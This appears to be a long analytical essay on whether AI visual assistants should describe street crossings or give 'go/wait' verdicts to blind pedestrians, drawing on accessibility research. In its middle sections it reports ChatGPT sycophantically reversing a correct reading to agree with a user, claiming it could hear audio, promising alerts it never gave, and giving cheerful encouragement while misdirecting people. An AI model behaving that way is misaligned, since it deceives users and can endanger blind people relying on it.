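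A harder problem is that a description can be wrong. Someone who steps out after the assistant wrongly says "the walk signal is lit" is in as much danger as someone who steps out after a wrong "you can cross now". The usual reply is that users can check a description against what they hear. If the assistant says the walk signal is lit but the user hears cars rushing across their path, the user knows to doubt what it said about the signal, perhaps because the camera has caught the one for the other street. A verdict like "you can cross now" is harder to check this way, because the user might assume the assistant has seen those cars slowing down.

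Checking the app's reading against traffic sounds tends to fail where the description is most useful. One OKO user, who preferred the app to relying on traffic sounds, wrote that the lights in the area often changed when there were no cars around. At a junction like that, a wrong reading would also be hard to notice. Deafblind users may have little or no sound to compare the reading with. In a video accompanying *A New Accessible Pedestrian Signal for Blind Travelers*, the deafblind lawyer Haben Girma waits for OKO's beeping to speed up, puts her phone in her pocket and tells her guide dog "Forward!" She also asks how reliable the app is.

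Also, not everyone who uses these apps has the training that Aira's rule depends on. Another OKO user wrote that their mobility skills weren't "quite up to par", but that the app would come in very handy. That user might need an explanation of the dangers that remain when the walk sign is lit, such as drivers turning across the crossing.

### Two descriptions of the street with the van

A poor description of the street might be: "You're on a quiet residential street with trees on both sides. A white van is parked to your left. No cars are visible." Although all of this could be true, the user has to listen to a detail about trees while trying to hear traffic, and "quiet" is a guess from a picture. The assistant mentions the van but not that it hides the lane nearest the user, and "No cars are visible" sounds like permission to cross.

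A better answer would be, "A parked van on your left hides the near lane, so I can't see traffic coming from that side." This takes about seven seconds to say. The assistant doesn't mention the far lane unless the user asks, because the user could easily take "the far lane is empty" to mean "the road is empty", and the far lane may not stay empty. The assistant then stops talking so that the user can listen.

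If the user asks what would help, the assistant can say that the view up the near lane improves as they walk to the right, away from the van. If the van is 7 feet wide and the lane is 11 feet wide, they would have to walk at least 75 feet (23 metres) before a camera at the kerb could show a car 210 feet away in that lane. Many people would rather look for a junction with a signal. If they found one, the assistant could tell them when the walk sign came on, and they could confirm it by listening for the parallel traffic.

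## The view that it should give a verdict with its risk

A sighted person at a kerb looks both ways and usually knows within a few seconds whether to cross. They judge the width of the road, the distance and speed of each car, and their own pace all at once. A blind pedestrian listening to a spoken description gets the same facts one at a time and has to combine them. People who favour a verdict think the assistant should combine the facts itself, tell the user whether to cross, and say how likely that answer is to be wrong.

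They also argue that withholding an answer doesn't remove the risk. A traveller who gets no answer may guess or give up the trip. A new route usually has new crossings, and *Route Learning by Blind and Partially Sighted People*, which draws on interviews with 100 people in five countries, found that they preferred routes they knew but did not want to be restricted to them.

### The dignity of risk

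The moral argument for this view is known as "the dignity of risk", a phrase from an article about people with intellectual disabilities. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, Perske (1972) described a tour of Sweden and Denmark, where he saw people with these disabilities run heavy punch presses and find their own way home across Stockholm. He argued that everyone is owed a fair share of ordinary risk, and that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". In *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, Garland-Thomson (2022) writes as a disabled scholar who is uncomfortable with Perske's vocabulary and his unquestioned use of "normal", but still finds value in his thinking about risk.

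*Understanding Nature Engagement Experiences of Blind People* (2026) applies the idea to blindness. Protective relatives and reliance on companions often limited where and when blind participants could explore, even though they were capable of more. These limits frustrated participants, but they did not reject safety. The study recommends treating safety as a baseline and building autonomy on top of it.

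One of Perske's examples is a workshop where young deaf men with intellectual disabilities used heavy lathes. A hearing worker can tell from the noise that a machine is about to break, so the foreman taught these men to watch for signs of this instead. They took a normal risk, but with a replacement for the warning they couldn't hear. A safety verdict that says only "you can cross now" doesn't meet that standard. If crossing carries a 1-in-500 chance of a collision and the user doesn't know that, the user hasn't chosen to take the risk.

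The argument is also stronger against refusing than against describing, because a user who gets a good description makes their own decision too. Anyone who prefers a verdict to a description has to think that the assistant can combine the facts faster or better than the user can. Zandi and colleagues instead favour an assistant that passes on only visual facts it can verify and doesn't speculate. Some users may agree. The participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) tolerated mistakes in tasks done for convenience but wanted strict accuracy where safety was at stake, and one would double-check anything the AI said about medicine.

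### How an instructor grades a crossing

Orientation and mobility instructors have long graded the risk of uncertain crossings, and their method is the best human precedent for this view. In *Risk Analysis for Crossing a Street with a Situation of Uncertainty*, Dona Sauerburger describes assessing a two-lane street at Gallaudet University with AJ, a student who is totally blind and has a hearing loss. Cars from the east had to stop at the crosswalk, so she and AJ considered only those from the west, which pulled out from a stop sign or a parking garage 30 to 40 feet away. AJ couldn't hear some of them until they were passing.

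Her checklist, *Risk Analysis for Situations of Uncertainty*, breaks the danger into three steps. An undetected vehicle has to arrive during the crossing, hit the pedestrian, and cause serious injury or death.

AJ judged a surprise unlikely because only two or three vehicles came by every five minutes. If AJ needed seven seconds to cross and the vehicles came at random, the chance of one arriving in that time was about 6%. A collision seemed even less likely, since the drivers were moving slowly and expected pedestrians, and AJ carried a cane. Sauerburger tested this by taking a cane and stepping out in front of seven drivers. An illegally parked minivan hid her from three of them until she was a few steps into the road. All seven stopped, although two of those three kept moving at first. At such low speeds, the chance of serious injury or death in a collision was under 20%.

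AJ decided the risk was acceptable. Sauerburger explained that this conclusion held only for the conditions they had looked at, and that ice, darkness or the evening rush would change it. She also gave AJ a card for asking passers-by for help.

*Teaching students to recognize and deal with Situations of Uncertainty* (Troisi and Sauerburger, 2022) describes another student, who made the opposite decision. She needed 13 seconds to cross a residential street but heard one approaching car only 7 seconds before it arrived. She and her instructor rated both a surprise and a collision as moderately likely. Traffic was moving at 25 to 30 mph, so a collision would have had a 42% chance of causing serious injury or death. She decided not to cross, and they discussed alternatives.

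An assistant could copy the structure of this method more easily than it could match its evidence. If a third of drivers at AJ's crossing failed to stop, seven in a row would still stop about 6% of the time. That uncertainty is tolerable when the conclusion is "unlikely", but seven drivers are too few to support a figure like 1 in 5,000. The instructors also leave the verdict to the traveller, and *Decide whether the risk is acceptable* advises them not to ask whether it is safe to cross when they mean to ask whether the student can detect traffic early enough.

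### Asking a model for a score

In 2024, Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-4V, the OpenAI model behind the first version of Be My AI, to score 55 scenes at crossings from −2 (totally dangerous) to 2 (totally safe) and to give its reasons. To capture the scenes, they steered a four-legged robot to the crossings and combined the views from its front, left, right and downward cameras into a single image. One of the researchers drove a car to create dangerous scenes.

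Three researchers labelled the scenes by fixed rules. They gave a scene −2 if a car was approaching and −1 if the signal showed "don't walk" but no car was approaching. They gave the top score only if the parallel traffic had a green light and other people were already crossing. Even with the same rules, the researchers sometimes disagreed. Their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

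With only the image and the scoring criteria, GPT-4V matched the human label in 14 scenes out of 55, or 25%. Random guessing among five scores would get 20%. The researchers then varied what they gave the model:

| Added to the basic prompt | Scenes matched (of 55) | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0.36 |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 9 | 0.25 |
| Boxes around detected objects | 18 | 0.12 |
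| Coloured outlines of objects | 25 | 0.28 |
| Arrows showing average motion | 25 | 0.43 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the model too sensitive to anything its instructions mentioned, so it treated a distant car as a danger merely because it was there. The boxes sometimes covered the traffic lights. The coloured outlines made the model more likely to score scenes as unsafe, which raised its accuracy partly because most of the scenes were unsafe. The arrows helped by showing which way the cars were going. In two published examples, the model without arrows reported that no car was approaching when one was. It still called those scenes dangerous, but only because the pedestrian signal was red.

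The accuracy scores don't show how often the model called a dangerous scene safe, which is the most important number for a safety verdict. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) makes this point about smart glasses in general, arguing that overall accuracy hides the difference between missed hazards and false alarms, which do different kinds of harm. A more basic flaw is that the labelling rules treat a scene in which moving cars are "not visible" the same as one in which there are none, so a lane hidden behind a parked van could count toward "totally safe".

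GPT-4V is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Later researchers have changed the task as well as the models. *WalkVLM* (2024) asked models to rate the danger to a blind person walking straight ahead as one of three levels, and to give walking instructions. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, showed small models two-second clips from virtual reality and asked whether the pedestrian would cross or yield in the next second. Without extra training, the models were right 57% to 63% of the time, and always answering "yield" would have scored 57%. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help here either, and it increased the best model's response time from a third of a second to between two and four seconds. Training on similar clips raised accuracy to about 78%. But accuracy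 here measures how well a model predicts what people do, and people sometimes cross when they shouldn't.

In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions, including yes-or-no ones, about videos that blind people had recorded. Their system picks a style of answer from the first word of the question, so "Is it safe to cross?" would get a short, direct decision. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points on three models. In an example with an escalator, nearly all the comparison models wrongly reported a clear path, an error that decisive wording would make more dangerous.

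Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 test with the models of late 2026. Those models would very likely do much better, but a better score alone would not justify giving a verdict.

### How sure the assistant must be to say "go"

A wrong "go" and a wrong "wait" have very different costs. Let p be the chance that a car will hit the user if they cross now, H the cost of that collision, and W the cost of waiting when the way was in fact clear. The expected cost of crossing is pH. Waiting is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Crossing is better only if pH is less than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

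p < W / (H + W)

If H is 10,000 and W is 1, p must be below about 1 in 10,000. The first two links in Sauerburger's chain, surprise and collision, together give p. Faster traffic raises H, because a faster car does more harm.

Suppose a car would hit 2% of the people who stepped off a certain kerb without looking or listening, and the assistant gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the way is clear. The table shows the chance of a collision after each of the assistant's answers, depending on what share of dangerous cars it detects.

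| Dangerous cars detected | Chance of a collision after an alarm | Chance of a collision after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 21% | 1 in 140 |
| 90% | 27% | 1 in 470 |
| 99% | 29% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 99.9% | 29% | 1 in 47,000 |

In every row, an alarm is a very good reason to wait, but the absence of an alarm justifies "go" only in the last. An assistant that detects 90% of dangerous cars would be useful at a kerb, but its "go" would carry more than 20 times the acceptable risk. An assistant could therefore start warning users to wait long before it was accurate enough to tell them to go.

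Some research systems are near the top of the table. *Small yet Assistive* (2026) reports that a model aimed at low-vision users covered 66% of moving hazards but only 5% of changes in level, such as stairs and kerbs. Its developers say it isn't reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely on their own. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) applied a risk model from driver-assistance systems to recordings from NOA, a wearable device for blind pedestrians. Its collision warnings were 67% accurate, compared with 51% for simpler rules that used only distance or time to contact. That may be accurate enough for warning users of a hazard, but it is far too low for telling them they can cross.

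In *Learning From the Blind…*, the blind poet Kuusisto (2022) describes a similar division of labour with his guide dog, which can veto his commands but doesn't decide when to set off.

Users may take an assistant's silence as "go" if it can only veto, just as they may with one that declines but warns of visible cars. In the 90% row, the chance of a collision when the assistant is silent is 1 in 470. The assistant could say, "I don't see a car, but I can't tell you it's clear," which is close to what an assistant that only describes would say.

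### Who decides what a wait is worth

The threshold of 1 in 10,000 is an example, and a lenient one. If W is the harm of a one-minute wait, setting H at 10,000 makes a collision as bad as 10,000 wasted minutes, or about a week. Someone who crossed four times a day at that risk could expect a car to hit them about once every seven years. Most people would want H far higher. At a million, the same person could expect a collision about once in 700 years, and even the assistant that detects 99.9% of dangerous cars could no longer say "go".

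The burden of waiting varies too. One more minute at the kerb matters little, but if the assistant never says "go", the user may face a long detour or miss an appointment. With H at 10,000 and W at 50, the threshold rises to about 1 in 200, and the assistant that detects 90% of dangerous cars could say "go" after all. Sighted people also make this trade-off. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains simulated pedestrians to balance safety against delay and the effort of moving.

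A company choosing these values has a reason to set H very high and W near zero, because it might have to answer for a collision but never for a user's wasted time. Its assistant would then say "wait" at every kerb, which amounts to refusing to answer. Sauerburger (2005), in *Street Crossings*, gives the decision to the student, or to a guardian where appropriate, and makes the instructor responsible for ensuring that whoever decides understands the risk. She also wants travellers to know their alternatives first, because some who would accept a risk prefer a safer option once they hear of it. An assistant could let users choose a setting at home, perhaps with an instructor's help. But drivers also suffer when they hit someone, and they would have no say in the setting.

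Two numbers also probably can't capture how people decide. Carlo, a blind traveller, analysed a busy but very slow street with Sauerburger and turned the crossing down even though the risk was very low. He didn't like crossing without knowing what was happening around him. Cecilia analysed the same crossing and accepted it. A setting based only on injury and delay would have given them the same verdict.

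### Better than perfect, or better than unaided?

A fixed threshold can also be too strict. People who favour verdicts argue that companies should compare the assistant with what the user would do without it, since nobody crosses streets at zero risk. Suppose a user who relies on hearing alone steps out in front of a car once in 1,000 crossings, and the assistant's "go" is wrong once in 4,000. The assistant fails the 1-in-10,000 test, yet following it would prevent three out of four of this user's mistakes. A company that withheld the verdict until it met the threshold would leave the user in more danger in the meantime.

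This is a good argument when the user would have crossed anyway. But the student who decided not to cross the residential street ran no risk there. An assistant that persuaded her to cross would have added some danger, though it would also have saved her a detour. If an assistant cuts the risk of each crossing to a quarter and a user then crosses four times as often, she will step out in front of a car as often as before, but she will also make many more journeys. The user should decide whether that is a good trade.

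The comparison also differs between people and between streets. A traveller with excellent hearing who makes one mistake in 10,000 crossings would be worse off obeying the assistant. Safety could improve on average even if many such travellers were worse off, so a company would need error rates for different groups of users at different kinds of crossing. No published study seems to have measured aided and unaided error rates on the same streets.

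Most users would listen for traffic as well as ask the assistant. If the two kinds of mistake in the example were independent, the user and the assistant would both be wrong only once in four million crossings. But these mistakes often won't be independent, because an obstacle that hides a car from the camera can also muffle its engine.

### "Wait", beside the parked van

At the kerb beside the parked van, an assistant following this view would say, "Wait. A van on your left hides the near lane." The instruction comes first so that the user can act on it before hearing the reason.

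The verdict stays the same across a wide range of assumptions. Suppose, as before, that there is a 10% chance of a dangerous car in the hidden lane, and that one driver in ten would fail to stop in time. The chance of a collision is then 1 in 100, even if the far lane is empty. With H at 10,000, crossing is the better choice only if a needless wait is more than about 100 times as bad as a minute at the kerb.

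But the assistant shouldn't announce "1 in 100", because it would have guessed both figures behind it. It can't count cars it can't see, and it doesn't know how drivers behave on this street. Researchers have begun to work on driver behaviour, and *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) uses models to predict whether drivers will yield at junctions without signals. Until there are reliable figures for streets like this one, the assistant can honestly offer only "wait" and the reason for it.

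If the user still decides to go, the assistant could warn them of any car that comes into view, but it shouldn't suggest that drivers will stop as they did for Sauerburger when she stepped out from behind the minivan. Those drivers had just pulled away from a standstill, whereas drivers on this street are already at full speed.

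## Whether the assistants see well enough: studies and failure reports

Unless an assistant always declines to answer, it needs to see the street well enough to describe it or judge whether it is safe. Most of the evidence on how well the assistants see comes from small studies of models that companies have since replaced. These studies don't reliably show how often today's assistants make mistakes, but they are more useful for identifying what kinds of mistakes to look for. Reading the picture more accurately would prevent only some of those mistakes.

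Chang and colleagues published the most detailed study of live video. Their eight participants, six blind and two with low vision, were aged from 18 to the early seventies. In two-hour sessions, they used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. In four tasks involving objects, participants had to describe a souvenir cup, tell two spice bottles apart, sort four spray bottles, and pick out the chocolate with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories. In five tasks involving places, they had to find an umbrella in a room, find the stairs or lift from the middle of a corridor, describe a building's atrium, find a sheltered bench outdoors, and work out how to tell a driver where to pick them up.

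None of the tasks was a street crossing. Two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when necessary. The study describes mistakes but doesn't count them. It could also have missed some, because a problem that affects one user in twenty has about a two-in-three chance of affecting none of the eight participants.

### What the assistants do well

ChatGPT did well when an object was still and in plain view. It read the cocoa percentages on three chocolate bars and correctly picked the highest. When glare hid a label, it asked the participant to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that this had worked and read it. It also helped a woman with some sight in one eye find a building's entrance. She couldn't make out the glass doors, so it told her to head for the bright area, and she listened for people coming in as she walked.

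*Beyond Visual Perception* covers interviews with 14 Be My AI users, ten blind and four with low vision, and 50 of the app's image descriptions. These users had similar successes. One learned that his earphones were on the floor between his feet, and another read gate numbers at an airport. They often did part of the work themselves, for example by listening for where something had fallen and pointing the camera there.

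A correct answer can still be useless. Li and colleagues, who developed the PAVE training method, point out that "yes" is enough for someone who asks whether a mug is there, but someone who wants to pick it up needs to know where it is. Six of the Be My AI users had this problem with washing machines and thermostats. The app could tell one woman that there was a thermostat on the wall, but not what temperature it was set to. Another user got a more useful answer by asking exactly what the arrow was pointing at. The same approach might help with a cooker. A user could ask where the knob is pointing, which is visible in the image, instead of whether the burner is off, which the model would have to infer.

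Assistants also leave things out. Be My AI described a photo of three eggs in a frying pan, down to the broken yolk, but didn't mention a piece of eggshell until the user asked about shells. The model could find the shell, so this wasn't a failure of vision. At a crossing, a user might not know to ask about a hazard such as a car waiting to turn.

### Outside the camera's view

Six of the Be My AI users said that a single photo often missed the obstacles and signs they needed. One described standing still and taking picture after picture, which turned a ten-minute task into about thirty minutes. Another said she could not tell whether she had photographed the right obstacle. The app could tell users that a picture was blurry or cut off, but not how to move the camera, and eight users turned to sighted people for help with aiming it. When one woman was looking for something with the lights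 off, the person helping her told her to turn them on. She expected that an AI would have said only "dark room".

Google's Guided Vision now tells users how to aim the camera, but this helps less at a kerb, where traffic comes from more than one direction.

Assistants sometimes answer questions about places the camera can't see. ChatGPT told one participant that a staircase was behind her while her camera was pointing forward, but the researchers' video showed no staircase there. A live assistant could in principle use earlier frames to identify what is behind the user, but ChatGPT seemed to keep little record of where people had been. It sent some participants back to places they had already searched and told one to turn around when she had just done so.

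*Multi-Objective Task-Aware Predictor for Image-Text Alignment* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the request was to cross at a pedestrian crossing in the 3 o'clock direction, directly to the right. Working from a single photo, the model placed the crossing in front of the user and warned of vehicles "approaching from behind you", which an ordinary forward-facing photo can't show. It then told the user to look both ways, although it was supposed to treat them as blind or low-vision.

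Researchers disagree about which pictures to use in tests. Kim and colleagues chose clear images of pavements and indoor scenes, partly because they think poor pictures understate what a good model can do with a modern camera. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 47 hours of video, about 44 of them from visually impaired people, and the recordings include blocked lenses, bad exposure and cameras held sideways or upside down. It also tests whether a model detects that the picture has become unreliable and tells the user to adjust the camera.

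The VIABench approach seems better for questions about safety. Modern cameras have reduced blur and noise, but they can't correct for a coat covering the lens or a phone pointed at the signal for the wrong street. A model that scores well on clear, well-aimed photos may still wrongly report no danger when the user's aim is off.

### Left, right and distance

All eight ChatGPT users complained about its directions, which Chang and colleagues also judged to be mostly wrong or unclear. Be My AI users had a related complaint. One said the app would announce stairs ahead but not how far away they were: "Are they going up? Are they going down? Is there a railing?" She would have learned this from a cane or a guide dog. Another user found that the app could detect obstacles farther away but might miss nearby ones.

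Kim and colleagues tried to measure these problems. Their main aim was to build a program that scores a model's answers as people would, which required a large set of human ratings. For each of 1,150 images, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote requests that a blind person might make, such as for help entering a particular shop. Sighted annotators removed unsuitable requests and added some of their own, ending up with 4,979.

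Small open models, including Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6, then answered the requests with directions, which GPT-4o mini revised. Twenty-five sighted annotators compared a sample of the answers with the images and rated them for direction, distance, safety, completeness, brevity, hallucination and overall quality. The answers often got directions and distances wrong, and most of the overall ratings were poor. The annotators also marked nearly 1,000 responses as containing hallucinations, though this category covered repetition, irrelevant details and steps in the wrong order as well as things that weren't in the image.

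One of the published answers combines these mistakes. The user wants to enter the first building on the left, and the model correctly says that the building is ahead and to the left, 15 to 20 metres away. It then tells the user to "turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although 10 o'clock is to the left. It also says the entrance is eight to ten steps away (about 6 or 7 metres), so a user who counted steps would stop less than halfway. Kim and colleagues present this as the improved version of an earlier answer.

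Directions like these can easily fail because the user needs every part to be right. If an answer contains six directions and distances, each with an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all six are correct is 53%. A small error can also matter a lot on the road. One hour on the clock face is 30 degrees, and someone who crossed a 30-foot street 30 degrees off course would reach the far side about 17 feet (5 metres) from where they meant to. At a junction, that could take them out of the crossing and into the path of the parallel traffic.

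The annotators in this study rated most of the answers "entirely safe and actionable" even though many of the directions were wrong. One published example scored 0.83 out of 1 for safety and 0.42 for accuracy of distance. For the safety rating, they judged whether the actions in an answer, such as walking a few steps or turning, were safe for a blind person to take. Turning left is generally safe, but not if the kerb is on the left and the door is on the right. A developer who relied on the safety score alone would miss such errors.

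### Who should judge the answers

Kim and colleagues also asked eight blind and low-vision people to rate answers. Six did so in interviews and four in a later online round, which included two of the six interviewed. They judged whether an answer was frightening or too long, whether it told them enough, and whether they could act on it. Their most common overall score was 4, apparently out of 5, which is much better than the sighted annotators' ratings.

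The two groups rated different sets of answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But someone who can't see the picture can't easily tell that the door is actually on the other side. Blind raters can judge whether an answer would be usable if true, but someone else has to check its accuracy.

Sighted raters can misjudge what is useful to blind and low-vision people. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), blind and low-vision participants rated computer-generated directions as less useful than sighted participants did. One blind or low-vision participant found some of the directions wordy or condescending. Blind and low-vision participants also wanted more specific instructions in a small space such as a kitchen than outdoors. Only a few blind people took part, so the difference in ratings is weak evidence, but a sighted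 rater might never make these comments.

An overall score can also hide the errors that matter most. In Kim and colleagues' data, the sighted annotators' overall ratings correlated at 0.85 with whether the answer seemed to contain enough information, but at only 0.35 with whether it was free of hallucinations. Part of this gap arises because annotators rated hallucination as yes or no and completeness on a five-point scale. Still, a long and complete answer could get a respectable overall score even if one detail, such as a walk signal at a kerb, was invented.

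### Objects misread and objects invented

An assistant sometimes detects an object but misidentifies it. In *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (2024), a post on the American Foundation for the Blind's website, a guide dog handler reports that the model nearly always mistook the dog's harness for a purse or some other leather object. It described two blankets on a rack as a towel and a red storage box. It also reported a pair of glasses on a table, which the writer thinks was a headphone cord draped over a gadget. Some of the wrong answers included hedges, but others sounded confident. The writer was still enthusiastic about the technology but advised readers to have a backup for anything delicate.

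In other cases, ChatGPT answered without visible evidence. It told one participant who was looking for the umbrella that it was inside her bed, but there was no bed in the room. It told another participant, who was facing a wooden door, that the lift should be behind it. When she asked how it knew, it said it had assumed so from typical building layouts. When asked about the calories in a carton of juice, it said that a serving usually had 150 to 170 and suggested checking the label. The cartons in the study had 35 or 100.

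These guesses are especially hard to catch because they are plausible. Lifts are often behind doors, so a guess based on typical buildings will be right in many of them. A user who has had several correct answers has no reason to suspect that the assistant was guessing. Streets are also fairly predictable, so an assistant could describe the usual layout of a junction and be right until the user reached one with an extra turning lane.

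ChatGPT also made false claims about itself. It told one participant that it could hear the sound around him, but when he asked whether it was really processing sound, it said it wasn't. Newer voice models do take in audio directly, but a user at a kerb who heard a claim like this might believe the assistant was listening for cars.

Four of the 14 Be My AI users had received descriptions that included made-up details. The app described an object behind one user, but she checked and found nothing, and a sighted person then confirmed this. It described objects beside another user's dogs, but she knew her home well enough to dismiss this.

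### Agreement and encouragement

ChatGPT gave some of its worst answers after reading the picture correctly. When one participant held up two spray bottles, it correctly identified both as ruby grapefruit. She asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, and it replied that they definitely were if the label said so. She asked what the label said, and it insisted that the scent was peppermint citrus. When she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, it apologised for misspeaking and thanked her for catching the mistake.

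This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or reassure the user despite contrary evidence. The participant noticed this herself, saying "ChatGPT has a tendency to say yes to what you say." She said that if she asked whether there were signs, it would assume there were and try to make reality fit that assumption.

The same tendency could be dangerous at a crossing, because people often ask about what they hope is true. A neutral question such as "What is the pedestrian signal showing?" may get a more reliable answer from the same model and picture than a leading one such as "The walk sign's on now, isn't it?" However, it would be unreasonable to expect users to word every question carefully while listening to traffic.

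A benchmark with one question per picture can't detect this failure, because ChatGPT's first answer about the spray bottles would have scored full marks.

Its tone made matters worse, because it told participants "You're almost there! Just a few steps forward" and "You're doing great!" while sending them the wrong way. One woman objected that the feedback was always positive, even though a person might be in danger. She imagined an assistant telling someone to keep going straight ahead when "they're getting ready to step off." Another participant said the humanlike manner gave him a false sense of security when the assistant was "dead wrong on certain things."

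### Promises to speak up

All eight participants tried to get ChatGPT to describe things continuously as they moved, and none succeeded. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice bottle he was about to rotate. It agreed, then said nothing while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another participant suspected that it only looked when someone asked a question. It told him that it could see the camera feed in real time and would describe what it saw as he moved. He panned the camera around the room, heard nothing more, and said it was lying to him.

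The man with the bottle concluded from the silence that the label wasn't readable. This was reasonable given what the assistant had promised, but the assistant had no way to speak up. Another participant asked it to tell her when there were obstacles in the way. If a user makes that request at a kerb and the assistant agrees, its silence will wrongly suggest that the way is clear, even if it has said nothing untrue about the street. This makes promising alerts it can't give one of the most dangerous failures in the study.

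Participants adapted by asking repeatedly. One asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it. Having to ask so many times is tedious indoors and would be worse beside traffic.

Liu and colleagues built VIABench largely around this problem. A model has to watch a video, alert the user to a hazard or useful landmark before they reach it, and otherwise stay silent. Many models respond only to prompts, so the researchers give each one a fixed question about whether to issue an alert and measure the probability it assigns to "yes" at each frame. The model issues an alert when that probability passes a threshold. Setting the threshold too low causes constant false alarms, and setting it too high causes missed hazards.

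The videos average almost four minutes, while an earlier collection used three-second clips from travel films. Long videos are a harder test because most of the time there is nothing to report. Liu and colleagues found that current models still struggled with assistance, especially with unprompted reminders.

### How users catch mistakes

The people using ChatGPT relied on their other senses. In rooms, they traced walls and tables with their hands and occasionally asked about obstacles. In corridors, where they had a cane to find obstacles, they mostly asked about signs and lifts. One blind man used his hearing to supplement what ChatGPT told him, and said that such tools were "never going to replace good old-fashioned human mobility skills". Another user wouldn't use it in its current state, and a third didn't trust it, explaining, "I will put my safety above convenience every time".

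Several also tried to explain their sight to the assistant. ChatGPT kept asking people to read a label or look for a sign themselves, which confused or frustrated six of the eight. Telling it that they were blind made little difference. One woman told it that she had a cane and couldn't see, but she felt it didn't understand. Another decided that it "was trained for sighted people but not blind people".

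Be My AI's users checked its answers against memory or asked a sighted person. Memory works well at home, as the woman with the dogs found, but not at an unfamiliar junction. Two users thought that even a human helper couldn't replace mobility skills at a street crossing.

*Beyond Visual Perception* suggests several other ways to catch invented details. Users could ask for a description of the whole picture, then of each square in a three-by-three grid, and check whether the descriptions agree. They could ask for descriptions from several points of view and look for details that stay the same. They could also tell the assistant what they already know about the scene, or send its description to a sighted helper, who can check it faster than write a new one.

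The last idea is the most promising because the helper can see the picture. A model that has misread something may misread it the same way in every square of the grid, and the researchers accept that asking for more points of view might produce more invented details. Telling the assistant what to expect could also backfire. Someone who tells ChatGPT that there should be a walk signal ahead is prompting it much as the woman did when she suggested peppermint citrus. All four methods are too slow for decisions about moving traffic, but they would suit a question about a cooker.

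### What better models would fix

The failures have four main causes, and progress in reading images helps with some much more than others.

| Cause | Would a better reading of the image fix it? | How a user might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the camera's view | No; the assistant has to remember earlier frames or ask the user to move | By keeping track of where the camera points |
| Misperceived | Mostly, if the picture has enough detail | By comparing the answer with sound, touch or memory |
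| Invented | Partly; the assistant also has to admit what it can't see | By asking what the answer is based on |
| Bent to please the user | No; ChatGPT had read the spray bottles correctly | By asking neutral questions |

Asking what an answer was based on helped the woman at the wooden door, because ChatGPT said it had guessed, but the woman with the spray bottles asked what the label said and got another false answer. Researchers test accuracy and, separately, whether an assistant says when it can't see something.

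The unkept promises are a different kind of failure, because the assistant claimed an ability that the product didn't have. Companies can fix this by adding the ability or by training the assistant to say that it only looks when asked. Google advertises "proactive video" for Gemini 4 Live, so the ability may be coming, but an assistant that can speak without being asked may still miss a car that endangers the user.

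Some older failures clearly lasted into 2026. VIABench, published in July, still found models weak at timely warnings, and both the model in *Small yet Assistive* and Aira's AI still had trouble with stairs. The evidence on telling left from right is older and comes mainly from models released in 2023 and 2024. Today's models very probably misread fewer pictures, but that is less reassuring about directions, where the user needs several correct answers in a row, or about models' tendency to agree with the user, which doesn't depend on the picture.

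Developers could also find more of these problems before users do by involving blind and low-vision people early. A blind tester would probably have objected to "look both ways", for example. Zandi and colleagues cite a review of 75 navigation systems in which only 39% of the projects had involved blind or low-vision people in the initial design.

### Injuries and unreported mistakes

None of these studies or user reports documents an injury caused by an assistant's answer, but they are weak evidence that such injuries are rare. In the ChatGPT study, two researchers were on hand to prevent accidents, and the ratings in Kim and colleagues' study came from people sitting down with a set of pictures. The Be My AI interviews covered 14 active users, who described a tool they had chosen to keep using. Someone who had been badly hurt, or had given up on the app after a fright, would be less likely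 to take part.

Mistakes are also likely to go unreported. A user often can't tell that an answer was wrong, and even the researchers needed video to confirm that there was no staircase. Most wrong answers do no harm, because the user finds the step with a cane or the driver brakes. The user may then blame the driver and never connect the near miss with the assistant. Someone who does connect them may not report it, since Be My Eyes forbids using its service to cross the street.

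After a collision, investigators could struggle to establish what part the assistant played. They would need the user's question, the assistant's reply and the camera image from that moment. Without the image, they couldn't tell whether the assistant had missed a visible car, invented a walk signal or accurately reported that no car was in view.

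## Whether an answer is still true when the user hears it

An assistant can read a picture correctly and still mislead the user, because the scene can change before the answer arrives. "The far lane is empty" might be true when the camera takes the picture and false a few seconds later, when the user steps off the kerb.

### Where the delay comes from

In *OpenGlass*, Li and Yao (2026) timed an assistant they had built from a cheap glasses-mounted camera and a nearby laptop. It follows the usual steps, but the photo arrives over Wi-Fi, the model runs on the laptop instead of in a data centre, and the speech synthesiser reads the first sentence aloud while the model is still writing the rest.

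Over a real wireless link, the median delay between the transcribed question and the first sound was 993 milliseconds. Fetching the photo took about 400 milliseconds, and the model took most of the rest. Li and Yao also tested the same camera and speech synthesiser with models in data centres. The median rose to 2,065 milliseconds with Qwen-VL-Max, a Chinese model, and to 4,927 milliseconds with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they reached through a VPN. One Gemini answer in twenty took longer than 11,475 milliseconds. The VPN probably added a lot to these delays, so the Gemini figures reflect a bad connection more than Google's usual speed.

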